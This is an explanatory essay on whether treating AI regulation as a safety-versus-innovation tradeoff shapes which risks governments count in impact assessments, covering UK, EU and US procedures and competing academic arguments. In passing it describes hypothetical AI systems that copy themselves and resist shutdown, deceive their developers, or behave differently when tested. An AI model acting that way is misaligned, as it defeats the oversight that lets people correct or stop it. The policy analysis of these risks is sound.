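# Does Treating AI Regulation as Safety Versus Innovation Change Which Risks Governments Measure?

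## How governments decide which AI risks to count

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through new laws, binding rules, and guidance to the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines and consumer goods. Before proposing a rule with large effects, officials usually write an impact assessment, a document that compares the expected costs and benefits of the policy options. They estimate the monetary value of as many effects as they can and add up those values. They describe the effects they cannot value in the text beside the total.

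Many governments also present AI policy as a balance between safety and innovation. This is a tradeoff framing when it assumes that more of one must mean less of the other. Such language could plausibly change what officials measure, though it is not obvious that it does. A company's compliance costs are fairly easy to estimate, and so are some harms, because courts, insurers and complaints offices already record them. No such records exist for the chance that people lose control of an advanced AI system. Officials who have to weigh harms against lost innovation may therefore favor the harms with records. Risks that nobody measures, even large ones, rarely appear in the totals ministers use to judge a rule.

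### The framing in official words

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out Britain's policy ahead of any law. In the foreword, the minister, Michelle Donelan, warned that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation". The white paper also argues that regulation can increase innovation by giving firms a reason to solve problems that matter, and it cites product safety law as an example. It adds that people who distrust AI will be slow to adopt it. The white paper therefore treats heavy rules as hindering innovation and light ones as helping it.

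The European Union has recently discussed regulation in terms of simplicity and burden. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a communication on how the EU makes law, European Commission officials call in the same sentence for "innovation friendly" rules and attention to the long term. This is a mild version of the safety-versus-innovation framing, since a rule can be friendly to innovation and still be strict. The agenda has still had a direct effect on AI law. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written for the European Parliament, that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay and lighten parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in a package meant to help firms innovate and reduce their paperwork.

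The US government's wording has been blunter since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan: "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Kraus notes, though, that the plan addresses some risks.

This wording doesn't prove anything about which risks governments measure. Ministers sign the forewords, but departmental analysts write the impact assessments, using the same general procedures for AI as for plastic bags and food labels.

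### What loss of control means

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot correct or stop. If a system does something its owner never wanted, but the owner switches it off and repairs it, that is not a loss of control.

The British white paper offers six hypothetical harms from AI, and none of them is a loss of control. In one, hackers with little technical knowledge use a language model to run phishing campaigns. This is misuse, because the model does what its user asks and the harm comes from the request. In another, a lender's model trained on biased data discriminates by offering people different terms according to race or gender, but the lender can withdraw it. In a third, an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity it found online and the user gets hurt, which is a kind of product fault that safety law has covered for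 decades.

A contrasting hypothetical is a system that copies itself onto computers its owner does not know about and keeps working at its task after the owner tries to shut it down, which might happen without anyone intending it. Governments are familiar with the idea. Kraus points out that the code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 covers evaluations for "self-replicating" models.

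Catastrophic risk is a separate idea from loss of control because it concerns the scale of harm, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if the AI followed its instructions. An agency can therefore take catastrophic misuse very seriously without doing anything about loss of control.

### From an idea to a rule

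Most governments follow similar stages to turn a policy idea into a rule. Officials define a problem, draw up options, consult the public, assess the impacts and send the assessment to a scrutiny body. Ministers or agency heads then decide. The order varies, and a risk can be left out at any stage. The UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), a manual for civil servants, describes the British process.

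Departments must first show that the risk of not regulating is "credible and real". Expert argument or laboratory results might be enough for a hazard with no precedent, but records of past injuries would presumably meet the test faster.

At the options stage, departments must consider alternatives to regulation, such as voluntary codes. If they choose one that needs no legislation, the government's independent scrutiny body does not examine the choice. A department can therefore decide to leave a risk alone with much less documentation than it would need to act on it. The division of work among regulators leaves another gap. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that many AI risks fit no single regulator's remit and could go unaddressed.

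Whether a measure needs a full assessment generally depends on its financial effect on business, not on the size of the risk it addresses. Departments must usually prepare one when the measure's direct effects would cost or save business more than £10 million a year. The exemption for small measures does not apply to bills, and the department and the scrutiny body's secretariat can also agree to examine a low-cost measure if its wider effects are very high.

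The results of a consultation depend on who responds, how long it stays open, and how officials summarise the responses. The Commission's call for evidence on its digital package ran for four weeks in the autumn of 2025. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan and announced that they ranged from chip manufacturing and supply chains to workforce training and scientific research. It did not mention safety or risk in the announcement. A press release can list only a few topics, so this omission is weak evidence about what the comments covered, but the list does show which topics officials chose to highlight.

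When British analysts first assess policy options, the UK government requires them to include figures for the effects on business, even if these are only best estimates, but lets them leave other effects without figures. These instructions apply to every policy area. The EU has gone further in one case. According to Niestadt, the Commission did no separate impact assessment for its AI amendments, arguing that they were technical, yet it estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. It made this estimate before any full assessment had compared the saving with the harm that the delayed rules might prevent.

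Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee scrutinises departments' analysis of their proposals. It comments on how well a department has evidenced its case, "not on the merits of the policy itself". It gives a green or red rating for the rationale, the choice of options and the case for the preferred one. Wider effects on society get a separate grade, and a department can earn an overall green with a weak grade there. An assessment that barely examines a large, unfamiliar harm could therefore still pass. In the committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), 95% of 122 assessments ended with a green rating. Departments can revise their work after a first warning, so the figure may reflect real improvement. A department that gets a red rating can still ask ministers to agree to its proposal, provided it discloses the committee's concerns.

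In Brussels, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the Commission's draft impact assessments, but it has little to check when the Commission invokes urgency. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that under the Commission's April 2026 reforms an urgent proposal can go ahead with only a small assessment published after adoption, and that the Board has no power to judge whether the urgency is justified. The European Commission expects the same reforms to give more of its proposals an impact assessment, and allows itself to depart from the rules only in cases of extreme urgency. Which of them proves right will depend on how often the Commission finds that urgency is extreme. The European Ombudsman has already inquired into how the Commission decided that earlier proposals were urgent.

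The American counterpart is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. It reviews agencies' significant draft rules and their cost-benefit analyses, and can send a draft back. Circular A-4 sets the method for these analyses. If an agency doesn't draft a rule about a risk, the office has no draft to review.

Governments can still notice what an assessment missed when they review a regulation after adopting it. British departments must generally do this within five years. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November, down from 47 in May. Gibson, who chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, recommends the reviews partly as a way to find rules that hold back growth.

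Central government targets also encourage departments to measure the costs of regulation. According to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), British ministers want to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25%, worth £5.6 billion a year. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) propose that the government also measure and cap the costs of the rules themselves. They argue that departments face constant pressure to regulate while the costs fall on other people's budgets, so departments overlook the costs rather than the risks. If they are right, counting costs more closely corrects a bias. However, officials can meet a cap on costs without estimating any of the harm that a rule prevents.

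### Money, numbers and words

An effect is monetised when officials give it a value in money. It is quantified when they give it a number but no money value, such as 400 fewer complaints a year. It is unquantified when they describe it only in words, or as "low", "medium" or "high". Under British guidance, officials should monetise an effect where possible, quantify it if they can't, and otherwise describe it.

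Only monetised effects enter the net present value, which is benefits minus costs over a set period, with later years discounted:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. At 3.5%, a pound ten years from now counts as about 71 pence today.

A hypothetical rule requires AI developers to test their systems before release. It costs £10 million to set up and £20 million a year to follow. Customers trust the tested products a little more, which brings firms £5 million a year. The rule also prevents some complaints and makes a severe accident less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

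| Effect over ten years | How officials record it | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | Monetised | −£10.0 million |
| Compliance, £20 million a year | Monetised | −£166.3 million |
| Extra sales, £5 million a year | Monetised | +£41.6 million |
| 400 fewer complaints a year | Quantified | None |
| Lower chance of a severe accident | Unquantified: "high" | None |
| **Net present value** | | **−£134.7 million** |

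The table's arithmetic is correct and shows a net loss from the rule, but it gives no weight to the lower chance of an accident. If that reduction in risk is worth more than about £16 million a year, the rule has a net benefit. At £50 million a year, the total net benefit is about £281 million.

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the preferred option has a net present value of minus £351.1 million, and the reduction in harm from AI is among the benefits not given a monetary value. A negative total therefore does not rule out a proposal, but it leaves its defenders using descriptions of unquantified benefits to argue against a monetary figure.

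### Three senses of "measure"

People who ask whether governments measure loss-of-control risk can easily talk past each other, because the verb covers at least three activities.

The least demanding way for officials to count a risk is to name it on a list, which doesn't require them to put a number on it. Britain did something close to this in its 2023 white paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a central team to monitor AI risks, including unlikely but severe ones such as existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

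Testing takes more work because researchers have to run trials to see whether an AI system has the abilities or tendencies that a given harm would require, such as the ability to copy itself to another machine. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and both institutes later changed their names. Kraus reads the changes as part of a retreat from safety, but the British case does not fit well with the idea that an emphasis on innovation leads governments to focus on everyday harms. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, it announced that it would not focus on bias, one of the most near-term harms in AI policy.

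An impact assessment needs to put a monetary value on a rule's benefit. In the simplest case, the benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ is the probability of the harm without the rule, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the loss in money if the harm happens. A test result by itself doesn't provide any of these values. If a model copied itself in three out of ten trials, officials would learn something about what it can do, but they still wouldn't know how often such a model would try this outside the laboratory, whether people would stop it in time, what the damage would be, or how much a particular rule would help.

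A government can name a risk, and even test for it, but still leave it out of its cost-benefit analysis. In March 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology finished its impact assessment six days before it presented the white paper to Parliament. The white paper named existential risk, but the assessment's opening statement of the problem lists damage to health, bias and discrimination, and intrusions on privacy and individual rights. The department gave a money value to only one benefit, greater demand for AI products. It gave no value to reducing biased loan decisions or to preventing catastrophe, so the missing value for catastrophe is not, on its own, evidence that officials singled catastrophe out.

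## The case that the framing is mistaken and distorts measurement

Critics of the tradeoff framing make two independent claims. The first is that safety rules mostly do not hold back innovation, so ministers don't need to trade one off against the other. The second is that the framing leads officials to study the wrong risks, which could be true even if every safety rule slowed the industry down.

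### Does regulation hold back innovation?

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned the European Union that it was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). The usual evidence for this view compares European and American companies. In a 2020 count, European firms made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American firms.

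In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia University law professor Bradford (2024) accepts that the gap is real but disputes the cause. She points instead to Europe's still fragmented digital market, its underdeveloped capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and too little effort to attract foreign engineers.

Bradford also describes ways a rule can help the firms it binds. The economist Michael Porter argued that firms forced to redesign a product sometimes end up with a better one, or reach a new market before their rivals, and that these gains can exceed the cost of complying. Rules can also build trust. The European Commission argues that customers prefer companies with strong privacy protection, and Microsoft has said much the same, though neither is neutral. Bradford's best commercial example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users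 whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue then rose sharply. But Apple made the change at least partly as a business strategy, and it cost Meta billions of dollars a year, so the case is weak evidence that regulation helps the firms it binds.

Bradford also reports some of the evidence on the other side. The 500 largest American companies spent about $7.8 billion by May 2018 on complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and many apps left Google's app store after it took effect. Gans (2024), who models AI adoption, cites research in which patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Bradford thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about how AI rules affect innovation.

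Bradford is probably right that regulation is not the main reason Europe lacks technology giants. But this does not settle what one more rule would cost, which officials have to estimate in an impact assessment. A country's technology industry can be thriving or feeble for reasons other than its rules, so the state of the industry does not show how expensive any one rule is.

### When it pays to go slowly

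Most of Bradford's examples involve privacy or competition, where a government that regulates too late can often still repair the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead built an economic model of a technology that might do permanent damage.

The economy in the model has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them are unable to switch back. The more powerful the technology has become, the worse the damage. Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think that none is coming, so they learn by waiting. A sector should switch when:

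gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

The gain is the extra output in the current year. μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is that kind, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

Acemoglu and Lensman test this with a starting μ of 20%, a λ of 5% and an η of 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it is by then about 13% more productive. In a sector where a disaster would do yearly damage equal to the sector's output, the expected loss is about 11% of the old technology's output. That is less than the gain, so the sector should already have switched. In a sector where the damage would be five times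 output, the expected loss is about 78%, so the sector should wait. On these figures, the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

A more promising technology should take even longer to adopt. With a growth advantage of 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up little of it. This result depends on the damage being severe. If a disaster would do less damage to a sector than the technology is worth to it, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

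Private firms in the model switch to the new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A government could tax use of the technology in each sector according to the harm it might do there. If that is too hard, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

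The tradeoff remains in this model, since every year of waiting reduces output somewhat. But a rule that slows adoption can still make a country richer because it preserves the option to turn back. Slower adoption reduces the number of sectors stuck with the damage if a disaster happens, though it does not make a disaster less likely.

The numbers are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer, about 10%, from a survey of AI experts on existential risk. They call the paper a first attempt and list several assumptions that could reverse its advice. For example, some early adoption is worthwhile if people learn to use a technology safely by trying it in a few sectors, and faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse altogether. The model is also an awkward fit for loss of control. In the model, a sector that has not adopted the technology suffers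 no damage, but an AI system acting outside human direction might not stay within the sectors that chose to use it. If it spread beyond them, delaying adoption in one sector or country would protect people less than the model implies.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop its safeguards to win an AI race and write the rules after it has won. Abiri argues that this plan fails because AI capabilities spread to rivals within months, so the winner has no lasting lead to exploit. Abiri also argues that each country that speeds up exposes itself to every other country's unsafe systems, including, in the long run, systems that nobody can control.

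Short leads can also support the opposite conclusion, because a country whose rival is only months behind could lose its lead after a delay of a few months. Abiri's argument is therefore a stronger reason for countries to slow down together than for one to slow down alone. Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets and cites the growth of AI investment in Europe, but investors were also investing heavily in AI in the United States.

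The lawyers Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) describe another false choice, between addressing the harms AI does now and those it might do later. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, they argue that many rules help with both. Their example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for toxic answers also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how it acts in unfamiliar situations. A law passed to address present harms also gives legislators something to amend later.

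If this is right, it matters less that officials measure mainly near-term harms. Officials who counted only privacy breaches and biased loans could still require tests that help prevent a loss of control. But this depends on the rule. Testing before release may help with both kinds of harm, while a right to appeal a loan decision helps only with the near-term kind. Agencies also have limited staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute did choose between harms when it dropped bias from its work in 2025.

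### How counting could favor the wrong risks

Suppose that the tradeoff is real, and that a testing rule does slow AI developers down. Critics can still object that officials will measure the slowdown much better than the accidents the rule prevents. Their argument has five premises:

1. A rule's costs fall on firms that officials can identify, and officials can estimate them from working hours and wages.
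2. Its safety benefits are events that do not happen.
3. Reviewers press agencies for numbers.
4. Benefits without numbers carry less weight in the decision.
5. Agencies therefore build up data and expertise on the harms they can already count.

Most of the evidence comes from American health and environmental regulation, where federal agencies have had to compare costs and benefits since 1981.

The premise about costs is largely sound. If a rule requires 1,000 firms to spend 200 hours each documenting their AI systems, at £50 an hour, it costs £10 million. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, call most cost estimates "straightforward exercises in accounting". They add that regulators sometimes overestimate costs by failing to foresee cheaper ways to comply. An estimate built from hours and wages also leaves out the products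 that a firm never develops because of the rule. Lost innovation is also something that does not happen, so the people who worry most about it may also object to how governments measure the effects of regulation.

Benefits are harder to estimate for two reasons, which Masur and Posner illustrate with school lunches. If a school replaces potato chips with apples, the cost is the difference in price times the number of children. But the children may throw the apples away, so officials don't know how much the rule will change what they eat. Even if the children eat the apples, some of the benefits, such as self-esteem and energy, have no market price. Four rules that Masur and Posner discuss show how lopsided the results can be.

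| Rule | Costs counted | Benefits counted | Benefits with no money value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury from power plants | $9.6 billion | About $5 million from less mercury | Most effects on health and wildlife |
| School lunches | $3.189 billion | None | Less obesity and other illness |
| Prison rape | $468.5 million a year | None | Fewer rapes |
| Ships' ballast water | $92 million a year | $141–240 million | Most of the damage from invasive species |

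The prison rule is the closest to the AI case. The Department of Justice had put a money value on preventing one rape, but it did not know how many rapes the rule would prevent. For loss of control over AI, officials would usually know neither the size of the loss nor how much a rule would reduce its probability.

Gaps like these are normal. Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013, and found only two in which the agency had fully quantified both costs and benefits. Agencies gave no figure for benefits in 47 of the rules and no figure for costs in 20, including 11 that had neither. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 36.7% of 30 major rules that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023 "did not quantify either costs or benefits".

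These counts don't show whether the missing benefits were large. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a reputation as the best American agency at this work. The EPA left some benefits without a money value in all 45, and in 36 of them (80%) it left out benefits it had described as important, significant or substantial, or as possibly so. Europe was no better when Andrea Renda, whom Sinden cites, reviewed the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments in 2006 and found that officials had monetised some benefits in only 28% of them.

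This is good evidence that safety benefits go uncounted, but much weaker evidence that AI or catastrophe is a special case, because mercury and prison rape do harm every year and officials still could not value most of the benefits of reducing them.

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) applies the argument to rare disasters. A black swan is an event with extreme effects that people failed to predict. Kolt writes that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify, and that AI developers have little reason to address those risks themselves, since they would not bear all the losses from a disaster. Kolt proposes giving worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis. The article also criticises the proposed EU AI Act, not the version later adopted, for concentrating on immediate risks. However, Kolt attributes the neglect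 to the method of risk analysis, which officials might use just as badly even if they didn't frame regulation as safety versus innovation.

### Do missing numbers change decisions?

A gap in a table does more harm if ministers and reviewers give too little weight to the text beside it, and there is some evidence that they do. Sinden quotes Lisa Heinzerling, a senior EPA official under President Obama, who reported that White House review made the agency's staff very wary of developing rules with high costs and low monetised benefits. Heinzerling has long opposed cost-benefit analysis, and *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) concludes that it gives "biased and misleading results". But Cass Sunstein, who supports the method and ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has similarly observed that an agency is unlikely to go ahead with a rule whose monetised costs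 exceed its monetised benefits.

The mercury rule shows what can happen when an agency regulates without quantifying some of the benefits. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had decided to regulate power plants before considering the cost. Better numbers would not have fixed that legal error, but Masur and Posner think the 1,920-to-1 ratio of costs to mercury benefits significantly affected the court. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefits. The EPA had discussed the other benefits at length but had not put numbers on them.

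A dispute over wetlands isolates the effect better, because the wetlands and the rule stayed the same while the estimate of benefits changed. The EPA under Obama estimated the monetary value of protecting the wetlands. In 2017, under President Trump, it reclassified much of that value as impossible to quantify, which cut the estimate of benefits by 85% to 90%, according to Sinden. The rule's costs then exceeded its estimated benefits, which made repeal easier to justify.

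The economist Robert Hahn did something similar in a study of 136 regulations, entering zero for dozens of benefits that agencies had not valued, including those of double hulls on oil tankers. He argued that any other number would be arbitrary and that a zero gives agencies a reason to produce better evidence. Some economists go further and argue that acting on unmeasured risks does more harm than good. Richard Parker, a law professor, replied to Hahn that it is hard to believe rules like the one on tankers did no good at all. Parker seems right about the tankers, but his objection does not provide an estimate of the benefit.

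Some evidence also counts against the idea that agencies base their decisions on quantified costs and benefits. Agencies issued 36 of Masur and Posner's 106 rules with a figure for costs and none for benefits, so a benefit described in words can be enough. Another 48 rules had partial figures for both, and in 44 of these the quantified benefits exceeded the quantified costs. Agencies may have dropped the rules whose quantified benefits fell short, or they may have stopped counting benefits once they had enough, in which case the missing figures made no difference. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they cover only issued rules.

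Masur and Posner suspect that missing numbers cause errors in both directions. An agency that wants to regulate can claim large benefits that nobody can check, and an agency that fears a challenge can regulate too weakly. They propose that agencies make an informed guess and correct it as evidence comes in. Sinden draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gaps, arguing that if even the EPA can rarely complete the calculation, governments should set more standards by what protects health or what industry can feasibly do. The disagreement matters a lot for loss of control because Masur and Posner's approach relies on later evidence to correct the guess, and for a catastrophe that might happen once, that evidence could arrive too late.

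The claim that agencies then specialise in what they can count has the least support. In a 1995 rule on waste incinerators, the EPA put a money value on cuts in soot, acid gases and nitrogen oxides, but not in mercury, lead, cadmium or dioxin, for which it lacked data. In its 2011 mercury rule for power plants, it valued only one effect of mercury, the loss of IQ in children whose mothers ate fish caught for recreation while pregnant. Specialisation could explain why the gap persisted for 16 years, but the same result would also be expected if mercury were harder to study.

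### What official documents can test

Published impact assessments are a good way to test the premises about costs and benefits. Readers can check whether officials calculated costs from hours and wages, what share of the costs and of the benefits they valued in money, and how they explain each gap. If officials left out lost innovation as often as prevented accidents, the supposed bias towards industry would look much weaker.

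The opinions that scrutiny bodies publish show whether they pressed officials for better figures on harm or only on business costs, but not what they told officials informally about early drafts.

How much weight governments give to unquantified benefits is harder to test. Researchers can compare the options governments chose with the totals in their assessments, and Britain's decision in 2023 to prefer an option with a negative net present value counts against the premise. The strongest evidence for it would be rules that officials abandoned before writing an assessment, but those rarely leave a public document. Testing for specialisation would require assessments from many years, along with records of hiring and research spending.

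None of the five premises mentions innovation. They could all be true in a government whose ministers never spoke of a tradeoff between safety and innovation, so showing that officials measure the wrong things would not show that the framing caused this. To show that, researchers would need to compare assessments that use the same method but differ in how ministers framed the policy.

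## The case for regulating only risks that can be measured

Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists think agencies are right to concentrate on harms that have already been documented. They argue that a government should restrict a technology only when it can show that the technology does harm, and should study the other risks in the meantime. Few of them would ignore catastrophe. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel would give existential risks priority once someone shows that the danger is large enough. These writers and their critics disagree mostly about what officials should be allowed to do before then.

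### Evidence as a check on regulators

Broughel borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, to describe rules that agencies adopt before they understand a problem or even know it exists. By 2023, advocates of regulation had proposed a federal AI agency, licences for advanced AI products and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Broughel objects that these proposals often lacked details about both the problem and the remedy, which made their merits hard to judge.

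Courts and the public can also check a regulator's decision when it rests on evidence. Suppose an agency fines a lender because its model rejects too many applicants of one race. The lender can bring its own records to court, and a judge can compare them with the agency's. If the agency instead bans a model because it might one day escape human control, neither side has records that would settle the case. Kasirzadeh (2025) argues similarly in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits.

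The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on grounds of legitimacy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they also predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes justified but ask for stronger reasons when the harm is only anticipated, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists.

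Their historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The case for waiting for evidence is strong when harms are small and repeated, because an agency can learn from the first few. Suppose a faulty AI product would cause one £50 million accident a year for 20 years. An agency that waits for the first accident and then fixes the fault still prevents £950 million of the £1 billion in damage. But if the product would cause a single £1 billion disaster, waiting would prevent none of the damage. And if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not use what they learned to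 write a better rule.

Evidence about a risk can also come before anyone is hurt. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, in the same category of "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They therefore want governments to fund research, monitor how people use AI, and judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. The comparison is imperfect because YR4 was years away and observing it did not change its path, whereas AI developers keep releasing new systems, and a system might act differently when people test it.

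Narayanan and Kapoor expect the warnings to come early. They argue that if a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would never be put in charge of anything important. This fairly describes how careful organisations adopt technology, but the argument fails if a system behaves well in small tasks and badly in large ones. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can manage by examining a model's internals and adding safeguards outside it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a dangerous system would fail visibly while the damage was still small.

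Their 2025 essay predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society, but they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to start testing for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, partly to get an early warning.

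A warning helps only if governments can act on it in time. In their follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that rivals can match the most advanced models within months. They also doubt that the US federal government is good at the legislation, funding and coordination between agencies that a response would need. If both are true, a government that waits for the warning before preparing could easily act too late. This is a reason to prepare before the evidence is in, as they also recommend. It is arguably also a reason to restrict some systems that early, which they mostly oppose.

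### When a hypothetical disaster can justify anything

Regulators can make two kinds of mistake. They can restrict a safe technology, or they can leave a dangerous one alone. The error-cost argument compares the expected costs of the two. In the simplest case, a rule costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. The rule is worth having if:

p × L > C

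A rule that costs £1 billion and would prevent a £10 billion loss is worth adopting only if the loss is more than 10% likely. For a £1 trillion loss, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and for a £1 quadrillion loss, it falls to one in a million. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any rule, and nobody could show that the probability is too low. Broughel urges policymakers to avoid this trap, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come.

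The probabilities are also unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor note that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the trillion-pound example, a forecaster who estimates 1% would adopt the rule, while one who estimates 0.01% would reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that cost-benefit analysis based on such estimates is "unviable". Their argument is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the benefit of preventing catastrophe, including zero.

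Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describe the policies they think such reasoning encourages. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They blame the news media for much of the AI technopanic, since frightening stories attract readers. An editor at The Guardian reported that its article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best.

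The proposed remedies that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite are extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that preventing catastrophe might require mass surveillance, possibly with cameras that everyone wears, though he admitted that the idea had huge problems. The investor Ian Hogarth proposed banning work on "God-like AI" outside a single secure facility. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that measures like these would endanger human rights and global stability. They recall that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected human life to end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons, but humanity survived without such a government.

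They offer less evidence that fear of extinction has changed the law, and they acknowledge that most governments had not acted on these proposals. Britain appointed Hogarth to lead an AI taskforce in 2023 but did not ban private development. The one national ban they describe, Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT that year, was about privacy, an ordinary near-term harm.

The nuclear example also supports Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' case less than it seems to. They describe the management of nuclear weapons since Russell's time as voluntary and mostly peaceful. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who share many of their doubts about restricting AI, write that controlling the spread of those weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

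A risk can also be real even if the remedy proposed for it is extreme. The same inequality supports modest measures, which can be justified without assuming a quadrillion-pound loss. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its title means that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

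Michael Frank makes a similar argument in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023), although he also warns against an obsession with risk. He notes that NASA has spent $150 million a year finding and tracking large asteroids, and thinks that even a small existential risk from AI deserves attention for the same reason. Frank also wants to protect innovation, and he would have legislators start with the gravest risks partly because he expects this to prevent overregulation of everything else.

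### The uncounted cost of delay

Delaying a technology can lead to deaths that no one records. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also want governments to ask whether drug trials could be faster, since discovering drugs sooner will help few patients if testing still takes years. An opinion article in City Journal cites research in which Waymo's driverless taxis were up to 96% less likely than similar human-driven cars to be in crashes with injuries.

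Even a much smaller safety advantage would matter. Suppose a city has 1,000 injury crashes a year, and driverless taxis could replace a tenth of its driving at half the usual crash rate. Each year of delay would mean about 50 extra crashes. The police would record them as ordinary accidents, and nobody would list the delay as a cause, so an impact assessment would probably not count them against the rule.

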